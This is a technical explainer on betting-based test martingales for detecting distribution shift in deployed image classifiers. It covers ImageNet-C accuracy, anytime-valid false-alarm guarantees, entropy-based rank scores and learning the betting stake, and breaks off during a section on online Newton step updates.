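# Betting-based test martingales for detecting distribution shift in deployed image classifiers, and their false-alarm guarantees

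## Monitoring an image classifier after release

Betting-based monitoring is a statistical method for detecting when the images reaching a classifier no longer resemble those its developers tested it on. The monitor starts with one unit of play money and bets, image after image, that the incoming images have changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so its capital is unlikely to grow much. The monitor raises an alarm when its capital reaches, say, 100 times its starting value. With that threshold, the probability of an alarm without a real change is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitor runs.

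An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks a label for it from a fixed list. ResNet50, a neural network with 50 layers, is a standard choice in computer vision research, usually in a version trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, the network uses a calculation called the softmax to produce 1,000 non-negative numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities and take the class with the largest one as the prediction. A clear picture of a toucan might get 0.93 for "toucan", 0.03 for "hornbill" and a total of 0.04 for the other 998 classes. The output has no entry for "this picture is unusable", so the network still divides the total of 1 among the 1,000 classes when a photograph is too blurred for any person to name the object in it.

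Before release, developers measure accuracy on images kept out of training. This figure is a good forecast of accuracy in use only while the incoming images come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of picture appear with the same frequencies. A distribution shift is a change in the input distribution from that of the reference data. It can happen while the classifier itself stays the same, for example when fog settles in front of a roadside camera or a hospital buys a new scanner. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, give the example of a diagnostic system whose images get worse because the equipment degrades or the lighting changes.

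The most obvious way to detect a problem is to keep measuring the classifier's accuracy. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a monitor that does this. It needs true labels for at least some of the new images, though the labels can arrive late. In practice, they often arrive too late to help, or never. A biopsy result can come weeks after the scan, and a year of traffic footage may never be labelled. Without labels, a monitor has only the images and the classifier's outputs. Because the classifier is a fixed function, a change in the distribution of its outputs means that the distribution of its inputs must have changed too. But the inputs can also shift without changing the distribution of outputs, and a monitor that uses only the outputs will miss such a shift.

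### ImageNet-C: damage on a scale from 1 to 5

Controlled studies of distribution shift need images that have changed in a known way. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of algorithmic corruption to ImageNet's validation images. The types fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), and each has five severity levels, making 75 corruptions in all. Where possible, the corruption also varies within a severity level, so that each foggy image, for example, has its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corrupted images, because the benchmark is meant to test how a network performs on corruptions it was not trained on. CIFAR-10-C applies the same treatment to CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images in ten classes.

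Bar and colleagues measured how corruption affects the accuracy of a ResNet50 with group normalisation, a variant that rescales its internal signals using one image at a time and so doesn't need to process images in batches. It classified 79.95% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy at severity 5 averaged 31.44% over the 15 corruptions. The table pairs their figures with the real-world counterparts that Hendrycks and Dietterich give for each corruption.

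| Group | Corruption | Real-world counterpart | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | low light | 22.11% |
| Noise | Shot noise | light arriving in discrete units | 23.05% |
| Noise | Impulse noise | bit errors | 22.04% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | camera out of focus | 19.82% |
| Blur | Glass blur | frosted glass | 11.44% |
| Blur | Motion blur | camera moving quickly | 21.44% |
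| Blur | Zoom blur | camera rushing towards the object | 25.01% |
| Weather | Snow | snowfall | 40.30% |
| Weather | Frost | ice crystals on a lens or window | 47.00% |
| Weather | Fog | fog | 33.98% |
| Weather | Brightness | changing daylight | 68.82% |
| Digital | Contrast | lighting, colour of the object | 36.26% |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | stretching of small regions | 18.55% |
| Digital | Pixelation | enlarging a low-resolution image | 29.24% |
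| Digital | JPEG compression | lossy file compression | 52.59% |

The loss of accuracy varies widely around this average. At the highest severity, brightness lowers this network's accuracy by 11 percentage points, while glass blur lowers it by 69 and leaves the network wrong almost nine times in ten. Both are distribution shifts in the sense above, although only glass blur makes the classifier useless. The figures are also specific to this network. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested had a clean error of 23.9%, about four points higher. Severity 5 is the top of the scale, and every image in the test is corrupted. Images from a lens that slowly gathers dirt will look more like severity 1 for a long time.

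### What counts as a good alarm

Statisticians frame the task as a test of the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, meaning that every incoming image is an independent draw from the same distribution as the reference data. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) states this hypothesis for a single number computed from each image, such as the classifier's confidence. From the first image onwards, these numbers must all be independent draws from the reference distribution.

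A false alarm, or type I error, is an alarm raised while the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is false. Detection delay is the number of images between the shift and the alarm, so a monitor that raises an alarm at image 340 after a shift at image 300 has a delay of 40. Making a monitor less prone to false alarms generally lowers its power and lengthens its detection delay. In the extreme case, a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but also never detects a shift.

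A sequential test is a rule that looks at the data so far, after each new image, and either continues or raises an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas require of it that, under the null hypothesis,

P(an alarm at any time t ≥ 1) ≤ α,

where α is the false-alarm level that the user picks in advance, for instance 0.01 or 0.05. The words "at any time" carry the weight. The bound covers the whole life of the monitor, however many times anyone looks at it. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid.

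### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

A standard statistical test uses a number of images fixed in advance. After the images are collected, we compute a p-value, which is the probability of data at least this unusual if the null hypothesis is true. A 5% test raises an alarm when the p-value falls below 0.05. If the test is used only once, the probability of a false alarm is 5%.

If an engineer runs the test on a fresh, independent batch of images every day, the chance of getting through k batches without a false alarm is 0.95^k. By the 14th batch, at least one false alarm is more likely than not. Over 100 batches, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) likewise notes that a year of daily checks is almost certain to produce false alarms even if the model is perfectly stable.

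The engineer might instead pool all images so far and rerun the test as new ones arrive. Consecutive tests then share most of their data, so their errors tend to coincide and the false-alarm rate rises more slowly, but it still rises. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount a calculation that the statistician Klim McPherson published for doctors running clinical trials. Ten looks at accumulating data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, compared with 40% for ten independent tests. With no limit on the amount of data, the rate rises to 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes. The average of the data stabilizes as more comes in, but the test divides the average's deviation by a standard error that also shrinks. The resulting ratio keeps fluctuating, with excursions that grow very slowly and without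 limit, so it eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

Podkopaev and Ramdas measured the effect in a simulation. They generated sequences of up to 1,000 biased coin flips, with a 60% chance of heads, and computed lower confidence bounds on that 60% with an allowed error rate of 0.1. They compared a bound based on the textbook bell-curve approximation with one based on a betting method. A bound above the true 60% is an error of the same kind as a false alarm. When they computed each bound only once, at a sample size fixed in advance, both stayed within the allowed rate. They then recomputed the bounds as data came in and tracked, over 1,000 repetitions, the share of sequences that had produced an error at any point so far. This share "quickly exceeds" 0.1 for the textbook bound but stayed below 0.1 throughout for the betting bound. A thousand observations is a short run in deployment, where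 a busy classifier might process that many images in minutes.

Repeatedly checking an ordinary test also inflates false positives in simulations of other kinds of experiment. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports 10,000 simulated comparisons of two identical versions of a product, in which the false-positive rate of a regularly checked ordinary test approaches 1. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates survey experiments in which the p-value is recalculated after every 10 respondents. Ordinary p-values severely inflate the false-positive rate, while an anytime-valid version keeps it below 5%.

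### Stricter thresholds and off-the-shelf detectors

One fix is to use a stricter threshold at each look. For ten looks, McPherson lowered the threshold from 5% to 1.07%, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. This works if the number of looks is known beforehand, but a monitor with no end date has no fixed number of looks. α can still be split over infinitely many looks, and Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two ways of doing so.

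Giving the i-th look a share of α/2^i is valid, but when looks come at regular intervals, the bound never gets tighter, however much data arrives. The shares shrink so fast that the safety margin, measured in standard errors, has to grow roughly like √i, which cancels the 1/√i decrease in the standard error itself. Shares proportional to 1/i² shrink more slowly and do produce a bound that tightens. That bound was still looser than the betting bound at every sample size considered, because it ignores how much the successive tests overlap, so a monitor using it would raise the alarm later.

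Off-the-shelf drift detectors have the same problem. Farran points out that ADWIN, a popular detector that adjusts the length of its comparison window, limits the false-alarm probability only within a single window. The number of implicit tests grows as the stream gets longer.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days on a table of census records whose distribution did not change. The population stability index, a comparison of histograms that is widely used in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. The main cause is the customary threshold of 0.2, which is unsuitable for small batches, rather than repeated testing. With ten bins and 50 records, sampling noise alone gives the index an average of about 9/50, or 0.18.

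The study is small (five random seeds, no images). Singh credits a stricter threshold with substantially reducing false alarms, but the tabulated counts are identical with and without it at every batch size. False alarms are still a practical concern, because engineers who get an alarm every day learn to ignore alarms or switch the monitor off.

### Betting, from 1939 to image classifiers

Each time a monitor repeats a test without accounting for earlier results, it adds another chance of a false alarm. Betting avoids this problem by carrying a gambler's capital over from one image to the next. The capital starts at 1, and each image multiplies it by a factor fixed by a bet that the monitor placed before the image arrived. Losses on earlier images are never erased. If the null hypothesis is true, each bet is fair, so the expected capital remains 1. Since the capital also can't go negative,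 Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The monitor can therefore check the capital after every image, without declaring a schedule in advance or dividing α among the checks. If the images have shifted, the bets can become favourable, and the capital grows if the betting strategy picks up the pattern.

The inequality goes back to Jean Ville in 1939. In 2003, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues applied the idea to data streams by betting against exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the data carries no information. *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream* (2012) credits their work and uses the idea to detect changes. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) proposed running such bets alongside any prediction algorithm to detect when it needs retraining. Glenn Shafer set out "testing by betting"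 as a general approach to statistics in the same year. In 2024, Bar and colleagues extended the approach to image classifiers without labels by betting on the entropy of a classifier's outputs, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. They claim the first use of betting in test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to new data while in use.

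## Turning each image into one number to bet on

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, far too many to bet on directly. The monitor first uses a fixed rule to reduce the image to a single number, called its score. It then ranks that score among the scores of the reference images to get a rank value u between 0 and 1, and bets only on u.

### From class probabilities to a rank

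The usual score is the entropy of the classifier's output. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) still gives it as the standard example. If the classifier assigns probabilities p₁, …, p_K to its K classes, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K),

where a class with probability 0 contributes nothing. H is 0 when one class gets all the probability. It is largest, at ln K, when all classes get the same share. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that maximum is 6.91.

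Here is the calculation for a made-up classifier with three classes:

| Prediction | Toucan | Hornbill | Parrot | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.039 + 0.105 + 0.046 = 0.19 |
| Unsure | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 |

Suppose the reference set holds ten clean photographs with entropies 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.16, 0.24, 0.37, 0.55, 0.78 and 1.06. The rank value u of a new image is the share of reference scores that are no larger than its own. The confident prediction has entropy 0.19, which is above five of the ten scores, so it gets u = 0.5. The unsure one has entropy 1.03, which is above nine, so it gets u = 0.9. A single 0.9 is weak evidence of shift because many clean photographs are hard to classify, but a long run of values around 0.9 is much stronger evidence.

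Entropy takes little extra computation, because the classifier already produces the probabilities. It requires no labels, and the monitor only needs to store n numbers. It also tends to rise when the classifier is less accurate. Bar and colleagues cite evidence that lower entropy often goes with higher accuracy. In their data, even the mildest brightness corruption, at severity 1, made the entropies of a ResNet50 slightly higher than on clean images.

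### Why the rank is uniform when nothing has changed

Let F be the distribution function of the reference scores, so that F(x) is the probability that a reference image scores at most x. Assume for now that we know F exactly and that it is continuous and strictly increasing. Then u = F(score) is uniform on [0, 1] for any new image from the same distribution, a result called the probability integral transform.

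To prove this, take any v between 0 and 1 and let x_v be the score for which F(x_v) = v. Then u is at most v exactly when the score is at most x_v, which has probability F(x_v) = v. For example, 10% of clean images score at or below the 10th percentile of clean-image scores.

This makes the betting much simpler because monitors for two classifiers can bet against the same uniform distribution, even if the classifiers' entropies have completely different distributions. If the images are independent, so are their rank values. Any change in the distribution of the scores also changes the distribution of the rank values. If the scores now follow a different distribution function G, the probability that u is at most v becomes G(x_v), which differs from v somewhere unless G and F are the same.

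In practice F is unknown, so we estimate it with the share of reference scores at or below the new one. When the reference set is small, the error in that estimate can cause extra false alarms.

### Building the reference set

The reference images must be new to the classifier. A network is usually more confident on images it was trained on, so if developers used training images as the reference, ordinary new images would look shifted from the first day. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, state the general condition that the scoring rule must be fixed before anyone looks at the reference or incoming data.

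For their ImageNet experiments, Bar and colleagues held out a random 25% of the validation set (12,500 images) and repeated each experiment with ten different splits. Because ImageNet-C is made from the same validation set, they also removed the corrupted copies of the held-out images from the test data. Otherwise the monitor would have compared some corrupted images with their own clean versions, and the incoming scores would not have been independent of the reference scores.

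They also applied temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before the softmax. This is meant to calibrate the classifier, so that when its top probability is 0.8, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. They used T = 0.90 for the ResNet50, which sharpens its probabilities, and T = 1.025 for a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. For the ViT, they replaced the default image preprocessing with the version used in its training, a step they call crucial for estimating the reference distribution properly. The settings have to be identical for reference and incoming images, because a change in the resizing code can trigger an alarm just as fog can.

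The estimated distribution function rises in steps of 1/n, one at each reference score. Bar and colleagues interpolate between the steps with straight lines. In the ten-image example, a score of 0.19 lies three-eighths of the way from 0.16 (rank 0.5) to 0.24 (rank 0.6), so its interpolated rank is about 0.54. With 12,500 reference scores, each step is only 0.00008 high, so interpolation hardly matters.

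### Breaking ties at random

The uniformity proof assumed a continuous F, which rules out ties, but real scores can tie, for example because software rounds them. Suppose a logging system stores entropies to two decimals, and 40% of clean images end up with exactly 0.00. The share of reference scores at or below 0.00 is 0.4, so all of these images get u = 0.4 and no image gets less. The average of u is then about 0.58 instead of 0.5, even though the distribution of images hasn't changed. A monitor that bets on high ranks would gain wealth from the rounding and eventually raise a false alarm. Interpolation doesn't fix this, because the tied images still all get the same value.

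The fix is to spread tied images evenly over the range they share:

u = (number of reference scores below + V × number of reference scores equal) / n,

where V is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each image. In the example, the tied images now get values spread between 0 and 0.4, and the average of u returns to 0.5. Shaer and colleagues give this formula for monitors that rank each image against a growing pool. Kuang and Xia reach the same end by attaching a random number to every score, including the reference scores, and comparing those numbers whenever two scores are equal.

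### Shifts that a score can't show

Squeezing 150,528 numbers into one throws away almost everything about the picture. If a shift leaves the distribution of the entropies unchanged, u stays uniform, the bets stay fair, and the probability of an alarm stays at or below α. No betting strategy can get around this. (A shift can also change the entropies in a way that a particular bet misses, but a better bet can fix that.)

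Shifts that leave the entropies unchanged are easy to construct, because the entropy formula ignores which class gets which probability. A prediction of 0.96 for "toucan" has the same entropy as a prediction of 0.96 for "hornbill". If a camera trap that used to photograph toucans starts to photograph hornbills, and the classifier classifies both with equal confidence, the entropies won't change.

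A more worrying case is a classifier that is confidently wrong. If some new kind of damage makes toucans look like hornbills, the network may call them hornbills with probability 0.96, and the monitor will record an ordinary, confident prediction. Bar and colleagues warn that models which update themselves to minimise entropy can collapse into giving probability 1 to the same class for every picture, so that the entropy is always 0. A collapse from normal behaviour would show up as a run of very low ranks, but a mix of errors that happens to reproduce the old spread of confidence would leave the ranks looking normal.

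*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar objection to any monitor built on one predictor's score, because the predictor's overall performance can stay the same while its failures move to more critical situations.

### Likelihoods and embeddings

Any fixed rule that produces one number can replace entropy, and the false-alarm argument still holds. Shaer and colleagues list one option, the image's likelihood under a density model, which is a separate model trained on normal images to estimate how probable a given image is. This likelihood doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, so it could detect the switch from toucans to hornbills. However, it requires training a second model and running it on every incoming image. In their image experiments, Shaer and colleagues tested only entropy, so their results don't show how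 well this alternative works.

Another option is to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes in its layers to summarise an image. A common score is the distance from the new image's embedding to its nearest neighbour among the earlier embeddings. This requires a suitable pretrained network, storage for all the earlier embeddings, and a search through them for each new image.

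The choice of embedding also determines which shifts the monitor can detect. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) trains a network so that a betting monitor on its embeddings does not detect the shift, in the hope that a network whose embeddings look the same everywhere will also work everywhere. An embedding can therefore be designed to be insensitive to the shifts that a monitor is usually meant to detect.

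### A network that tells new images from old

Luo and colleagues trained a network specifically to detect shift. For each new image, their monitor draws an old one from a held-back set, shuffles the two, and has the network predict which is more recent. If the distribution hasn't changed, the two images are equally likely to have arrived in either order, so the prediction is correct with probability 1/2, however good the network is.

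The score here is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so no ranking is needed. With the bet Luo and colleagues chose, a correct prediction multiplies the capital by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. Reaching their threshold of 100 takes at least 13 images.

After each prediction, the new image joins the training data as an example of "recent" and the network trains a little more, so it can learn to recognise a kind of shift that nobody anticipated. An update took under two seconds on a laptop processor, which is fast enough for one image per flight but far too slow for a busy video feed. The coin-toss argument covers one prediction at a time, but a fair game requires each prediction to be a coin toss given all the earlier ones. Using each held-back image only once guarantees this, but the monitor then uses up one old image for every new one.

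The main tests used a flight simulator in which an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a runway. Frames from the same run look alike, so Luo and colleagues took one random frame per run and counted each run as a time step. In one test, they tilted the camera slightly, as if something had knocked it. The monitor detected the tilt in all 100 trials, after 21.8 steps on average, and raised no alarm in 100 trials with the camera straight.

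In another test, the monitor started with morning and afternoon images and then received evening images in order as the light faded. Luo and colleagues compared it with two conformal test martingales, which rank each image against a pool that grows with every new image. Both used nearest-neighbour distances, one between embeddings and the other between raw images.

| Score | Mean steps to alarm, day to night | Shifts missed (of 100) | False alarms with no shift (of 300) |
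|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0 | 2 |
| Distance between embeddings | 37.44 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between raw images | 161.18 | 34 | 2 |

An average of 14.45 is very close to the minimum of 13, so the network must have been right almost every time. The recency monitor raised its alarm at 5:12 pm on average and the embedding monitor at 5:30 pm. The aircraft consistently left the runway after about 6:20 pm. The raw-image monitor's average alarm came at 7:25 pm, over an hour too late.

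The false-alarm rates, 0.67%, 0.33% and 0.67%, are all below the guaranteed maximum of 1%. They are far too close to rank the methods, because each method raised only one or two false alarms. Each trial lasted only 200 images, so the trials don't test the guarantee over a long deployment.

I would not credit the whole speed advantage to the score, and neither should a reader choosing a monitor.

The two competing methods also used different betting strategies and ranked images against a growing pool, which alone can slow detection. Luo and colleagues did not include entropy in the comparison.

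Their results on CIFAR-10-C are more mixed. Recency prediction was fastest on 9 of the 15 corruptions, and distance between embeddings was fastest on the other 6. The table gives the mean number of images before an alarm, counting only trials with an alarm.

| Corruption | Recency prediction | Embeddings | Raw images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 17.4 | 226.7 (22% missed) | 177.3 (11% missed) |
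| Gaussian noise | 43.2 | 32.9 | 87.5 |
| Glass blur | 55.7 | 27.6 | 311.8 (79% missed) |
| JPEG compression | 315.8 | 36.1 | all missed |

Recency prediction detected the brightness shift 13 times as fast as the embeddings did, but took almost 9 times as long to detect JPEG compression. Compression barely changes a 32-by-32-pixel image, so a small network needs many examples to learn the difference from scratch. The pretrained network's embeddings were evidently already sensitive to it.

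### Is there a best score?

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values*, prove that the theoretically best score for a rank-based test of a new image is the likelihood ratio q(x)/r(x), where q(x) is the probability density of image x after the shift and r(x) is its density before. Among all scores, this ratio gives the new image the highest expected rank and, at a given false-alarm probability, the best chance of detection.

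Computing the likelihood ratio requires knowing what the shift will look like, but the result still explains the pattern in the CIFAR-10-C table. A score works well to the extent that it ranks images from most typical of the data before the shift to most typical of the data after it, and the right ranking differs between brightness and compression. The result also explains why recency prediction can work so well, since the best way to guess which of two images is more recent is to pick the one with the higher likelihood ratio.

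Dandapanthula and Ramdas address a different problem, finding the point of change in a completed recording. Because they have both halves of the recording, they can approximate the ratio with a pretrained classifier by finding the most common predicted class in each half and dividing one class's probability by the other's. One of their test sequences switches from bears to beavers, a kind of change that entropy can miss. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) instead estimates the two densities from the data and shows that the resulting score approaches the best one as the sample grows. Such density estimates need impractical amounts of data for raw images, so a monitor would have to apply them to a short summary of each image.

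A live monitor starts with no data from after the shift. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) instead learns from the ranks as they arrive. It divides the stream into blocks fixed in advance and uses a histogram of the earlier ranks to reorder the rank positions for the next block, so that positions that have become more common count as high. Reordering equal slices of a uniform distribution leaves it uniform, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee. But the method can only rearrange what the original score recorded, so if that score was entropy, it still can't detect a switch from toucans to hornbills.

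The practical way to cover more kinds of shift is to run several scores side by side. *WATCH* (2025) mentions earlier work that ran test martingales on several sets of features, partly to diagnose what had changed. If two monitors each run at α/2, the chance that either ever raises a false alarm is still at most α. For α = 0.01, each monitor's capital then has to reach 200 instead of 100, which is only one extra doubling.

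## The bet, the capital and the choice of stake

Before each image arrives, the monitor picks a stake λ between −2 and 2. When the image's rank value u comes in, the monitor multiplies its capital by the betting factor

b = 1 + λ(u − 1/2).

A positive stake is a bet that u will be above 1/2, a negative stake is a bet that it will be below, and a stake of zero is no bet. The capital S starts at 1, and after t images it is the product of the t betting factors. Bar et al. and Shaer et al. both build on this bet.

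The limits on λ keep the capital from going negative. At λ = 2, the factor runs from 0 (at u = 0) to 2 (at u = 1). At λ = 3, an image with u = 0 would give a factor of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, making the capital negative. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair at any stake, because u is uniform with mean 1/2 and the factor therefore averages exactly 1.

Here are two runs of five images at λ = 1. The second run mirrors the ranks of the first around 1/2.

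| Image | u | Factor | Capital | Mirrored u | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.68 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.44 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.19 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.96 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

The first run nearly triples the capital, and the second loses four fifths of it. The mirrored ranks in the second run are as unusual as the original ones, but the monitor bet in the wrong direction. With λ = −1, the second run would also have ended with a capital of 2.96.

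### Why growth is measured in logarithms

At λ = 1, five ordinary-looking ranks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give factors of 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4. These factors average exactly 1, but their product is about 0.81, because a 40% gain doesn't make up for a 40% loss.

The capital S is the product of the b values, so ln S is the sum of the ln b values. If the images are independent draws from one distribution, the average of ln b approaches its expected value, the growth rate, and the capital is roughly e raised to (growth rate × number of images). An alarm at a capital of 100 requires ln S to reach ln 100, or about 4.6.

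Choosing the stake to maximise the expected capital instead can make a typical run lose almost all its capital, even when there is a shift to detect. Suppose a mild shift makes the density of u rise in a straight line from 0.7 at u = 0 to 1.3 at u = 1. The mean of u is then 0.55, so the mean displacement m = E[u] − 1/2 is 0.05. The expected factor is highest at the maximum stake, λ = 2, where it is 1.1. After 100 images the expected capital is 1.1^100, about 13,800. But the expected logarithm of the factor is −0.157, so a typical run ends with a capital of about 0.00000015. The average is high only because a very small share of runs end with enormous capital. At λ = 0.6 the expected logarithm is +0.015, so the capital grows in a typical run.

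On unshifted images, the growth rate is negative for every stake except zero. At λ = 1 it is −0.045 per image, which leaves about 10^−20 of the capital after 1,000 unshifted images. At λ = 0.1 it is −0.0004, which leaves about two thirds. A good monitor therefore keeps its stake close to zero until the ranks provide evidence of a shift.

### The bet as a likelihood ratio

The betting factor b(u) is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, so it is a probability density on that interval. Under the null hypothesis the density of u is 1 everywhere, so b(u) is also a likelihood ratio, the density of u under some alternative divided by its density under the null. Staking λ = 0.6 corresponds to an alternative density that rises from 0.7 at u = 0 to 1.3 at u = 1. Staking λ = 2 corresponds to the density 2u, under which ranks near 0 almost never occur, and the monitor goes bankrupt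 if one does.

The best proposal is the truth. Let q be the true density of u after the shift and f any other betting factor. Since ln x is never more than x − 1, the expected advantage of f over q satisfies

E[ln f(u) − ln q(u)] ≤ E[f(u)/q(u)] − 1 ≤ 0,

because averaging f/q over draws from q just integrates f, which gives at most 1. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, use the same fact to justify betting with an estimated density. The highest possible growth rate is E[ln q(u)], known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the uniform distribution.

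The linear bet can only represent straight-line densities, which can make detection slow. If a shift spreads the ranks evenly between 0.6 and 1, the true density there is 2.5, and the ideal bet raises log capital by ln 2.5 = 0.92 per image. The best linear bet, at λ = 2, raises it by an average of 0.46, so it needs twice as many images to reach the same capital. If a shift pushes ranks towards both ends but leaves their mean at 1/2, no fixed linear stake gains anything on average, and the monitor needs a bet shaped for changes in spread.

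So a linear bet tests only whether the mean rank is 1/2. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, prove that every test martingale for the mean of a bounded quantity is a product of linear factors like these, with stakes set from past data. No other form of bet can therefore do better at this test, and only the stake is left to choose. The main argument for the linear bet is this simplicity, since the monitor has to estimate only one number, while the ideal bet would require estimating a whole curve.

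### The best stake and the 6m² rule

For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Putting x = λ(u − 1/2) and taking expectations gives

growth rate ≈ λm − (λ²/2) × E[(u − 1/2)²].

For a uniform u the last expectation is 1/12. If the shift is mild, the spread of the ranks stays close to that, so

growth rate ≈ λm − λ²/24.

The first term is the gain from betting in the right direction, and the second is the loss from variation between individual images. Setting the derivative m − λ/12 to zero gives the best stake, λ = 12m, and the growth rate there is 12m² − 6m² = 6m². Halving the displacement therefore cuts the growth rate to a quarter.

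Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*, give the version for observed data, in which the log capital of the best fixed stake is roughly the square of the summed displacements u − 1/2, divided by twice the sum of their squares. With t images, the displacements sum to about tm and their squares to about t/12, which again gives about 6m² per image.

I calculated exact values to test how far the rule can be trusted. The first three rows use linear densities, and the last two use ranks spread evenly over the top of the range.

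| m | Distribution of u | Best stake | Exact growth | 6m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | density from 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.0151 | 0.0150 |
| 0.10 | density from 0.4 to 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| 0.167 | density from 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.193 | 0.167 |
| 0.30 | even between 0.6 and 1 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | even between 0.8 and 1 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.96 |

The rule works very well up to about m = 0.1. At m = 1/6 it gives the maximum stake of 2, and for larger m it gives stakes above that limit. Since no factor exceeds 2, growth cannot exceed ln 2 = 0.69 per image, whereas 6m² would rise to 1.5. An alarm at a capital of 100 therefore takes at least seven images, however large the shift. The rule also goes wrong at small m if the shift changes the spread of the ranks a lot, because 1/12 is then the wrong value to use.

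### Learning the stake from past images

Nobody knows m in advance, so the monitor has to learn its stake as it goes. The one strict rule is that it must fix λ before the next u arrives. If it chose λ afterwards, it would always bet on the correct side. Even on clean images, betting this way at full stake would multiply its capital by 1.5 per image on average, and the capital would typically reach 100 and trigger a false alarm after about a dozen images.

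Any method of choosing the stake within that rule keeps the bets fair and the false-alarm bound intact, and a poor method only delays the alarm when a real shift occurs.

The standard measure of a learner is its regret. This is the natural logarithm of the capital that the best single fixed stake, chosen in hindsight, would have produced on the images so far, minus the natural logarithm of the monitor's capital. A regret of 3 means that the monitor has about a twentieth of the capital it would have had with that stake. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of images, the regret per image approaches zero.

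The two learners below both use the slope of ln b at the stake just played:

h = (u − 1/2) / (1 + λ(u − 1/2)).

A positive h means that a higher stake would have earned more on this image.

#### Scale-free online gradient descent

Bar and colleagues start at λ = 0 and update the stake after each image with

new λ = λ + γ × h / √(sum of all h² so far, including this one),

where γ = 1/(8√3), about 0.0722. The method is called scale-free because multiplying every h by the same constant would change nothing. No single step can be larger than γ.

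The method keeps the stake within its allowed range by using a clip value of D = 1.8. It skips the update if the stake is beyond ±1.8 and the new rank falls on the side the bet favors. The stake can therefore never exceed 1.8 + 0.0722 = 1.8722 in either direction. On clean ImageNet images, the stake stayed near zero, as it should.

The paper proves that the regret against the best fixed stake between −1.8 and 1.8 grows at most like √t. With the paper's settings and near-uniform ranks, the bound is about 27√t, or roughly 850 after 1,000 images. That is too loose to be much use for a monitor that needs a log capital of only 4.6 to raise an alarm.

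In practice the method does far better than its bound. In Bar and colleagues' tests on photographs with the mildest level of brightness corruption, the capital reached values up to 10^200. But the learner raises its stake slowly. For a mild shift present from the first image, the approximations above imply that the average stake takes about 280 images to get halfway to its target of 12m.

#### The online Newton step

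Shaer and colleagues use a faster learner, which divides by the sum of squares itself and not by its square root. If the reference distribution is known exactly, their rule in this notation is

new λ = λ + 4h / (1/4 + sum of all h² so far), then cut back to between −1 and 1.

The sum of squares estimates how sharply the log capital curves around the best stake. When the curve is sharp, the data determine the best stake precisely, so the steps should be small. After t images, a typical step is proportional to 1/t, compared with 1/√t for gradient descent.

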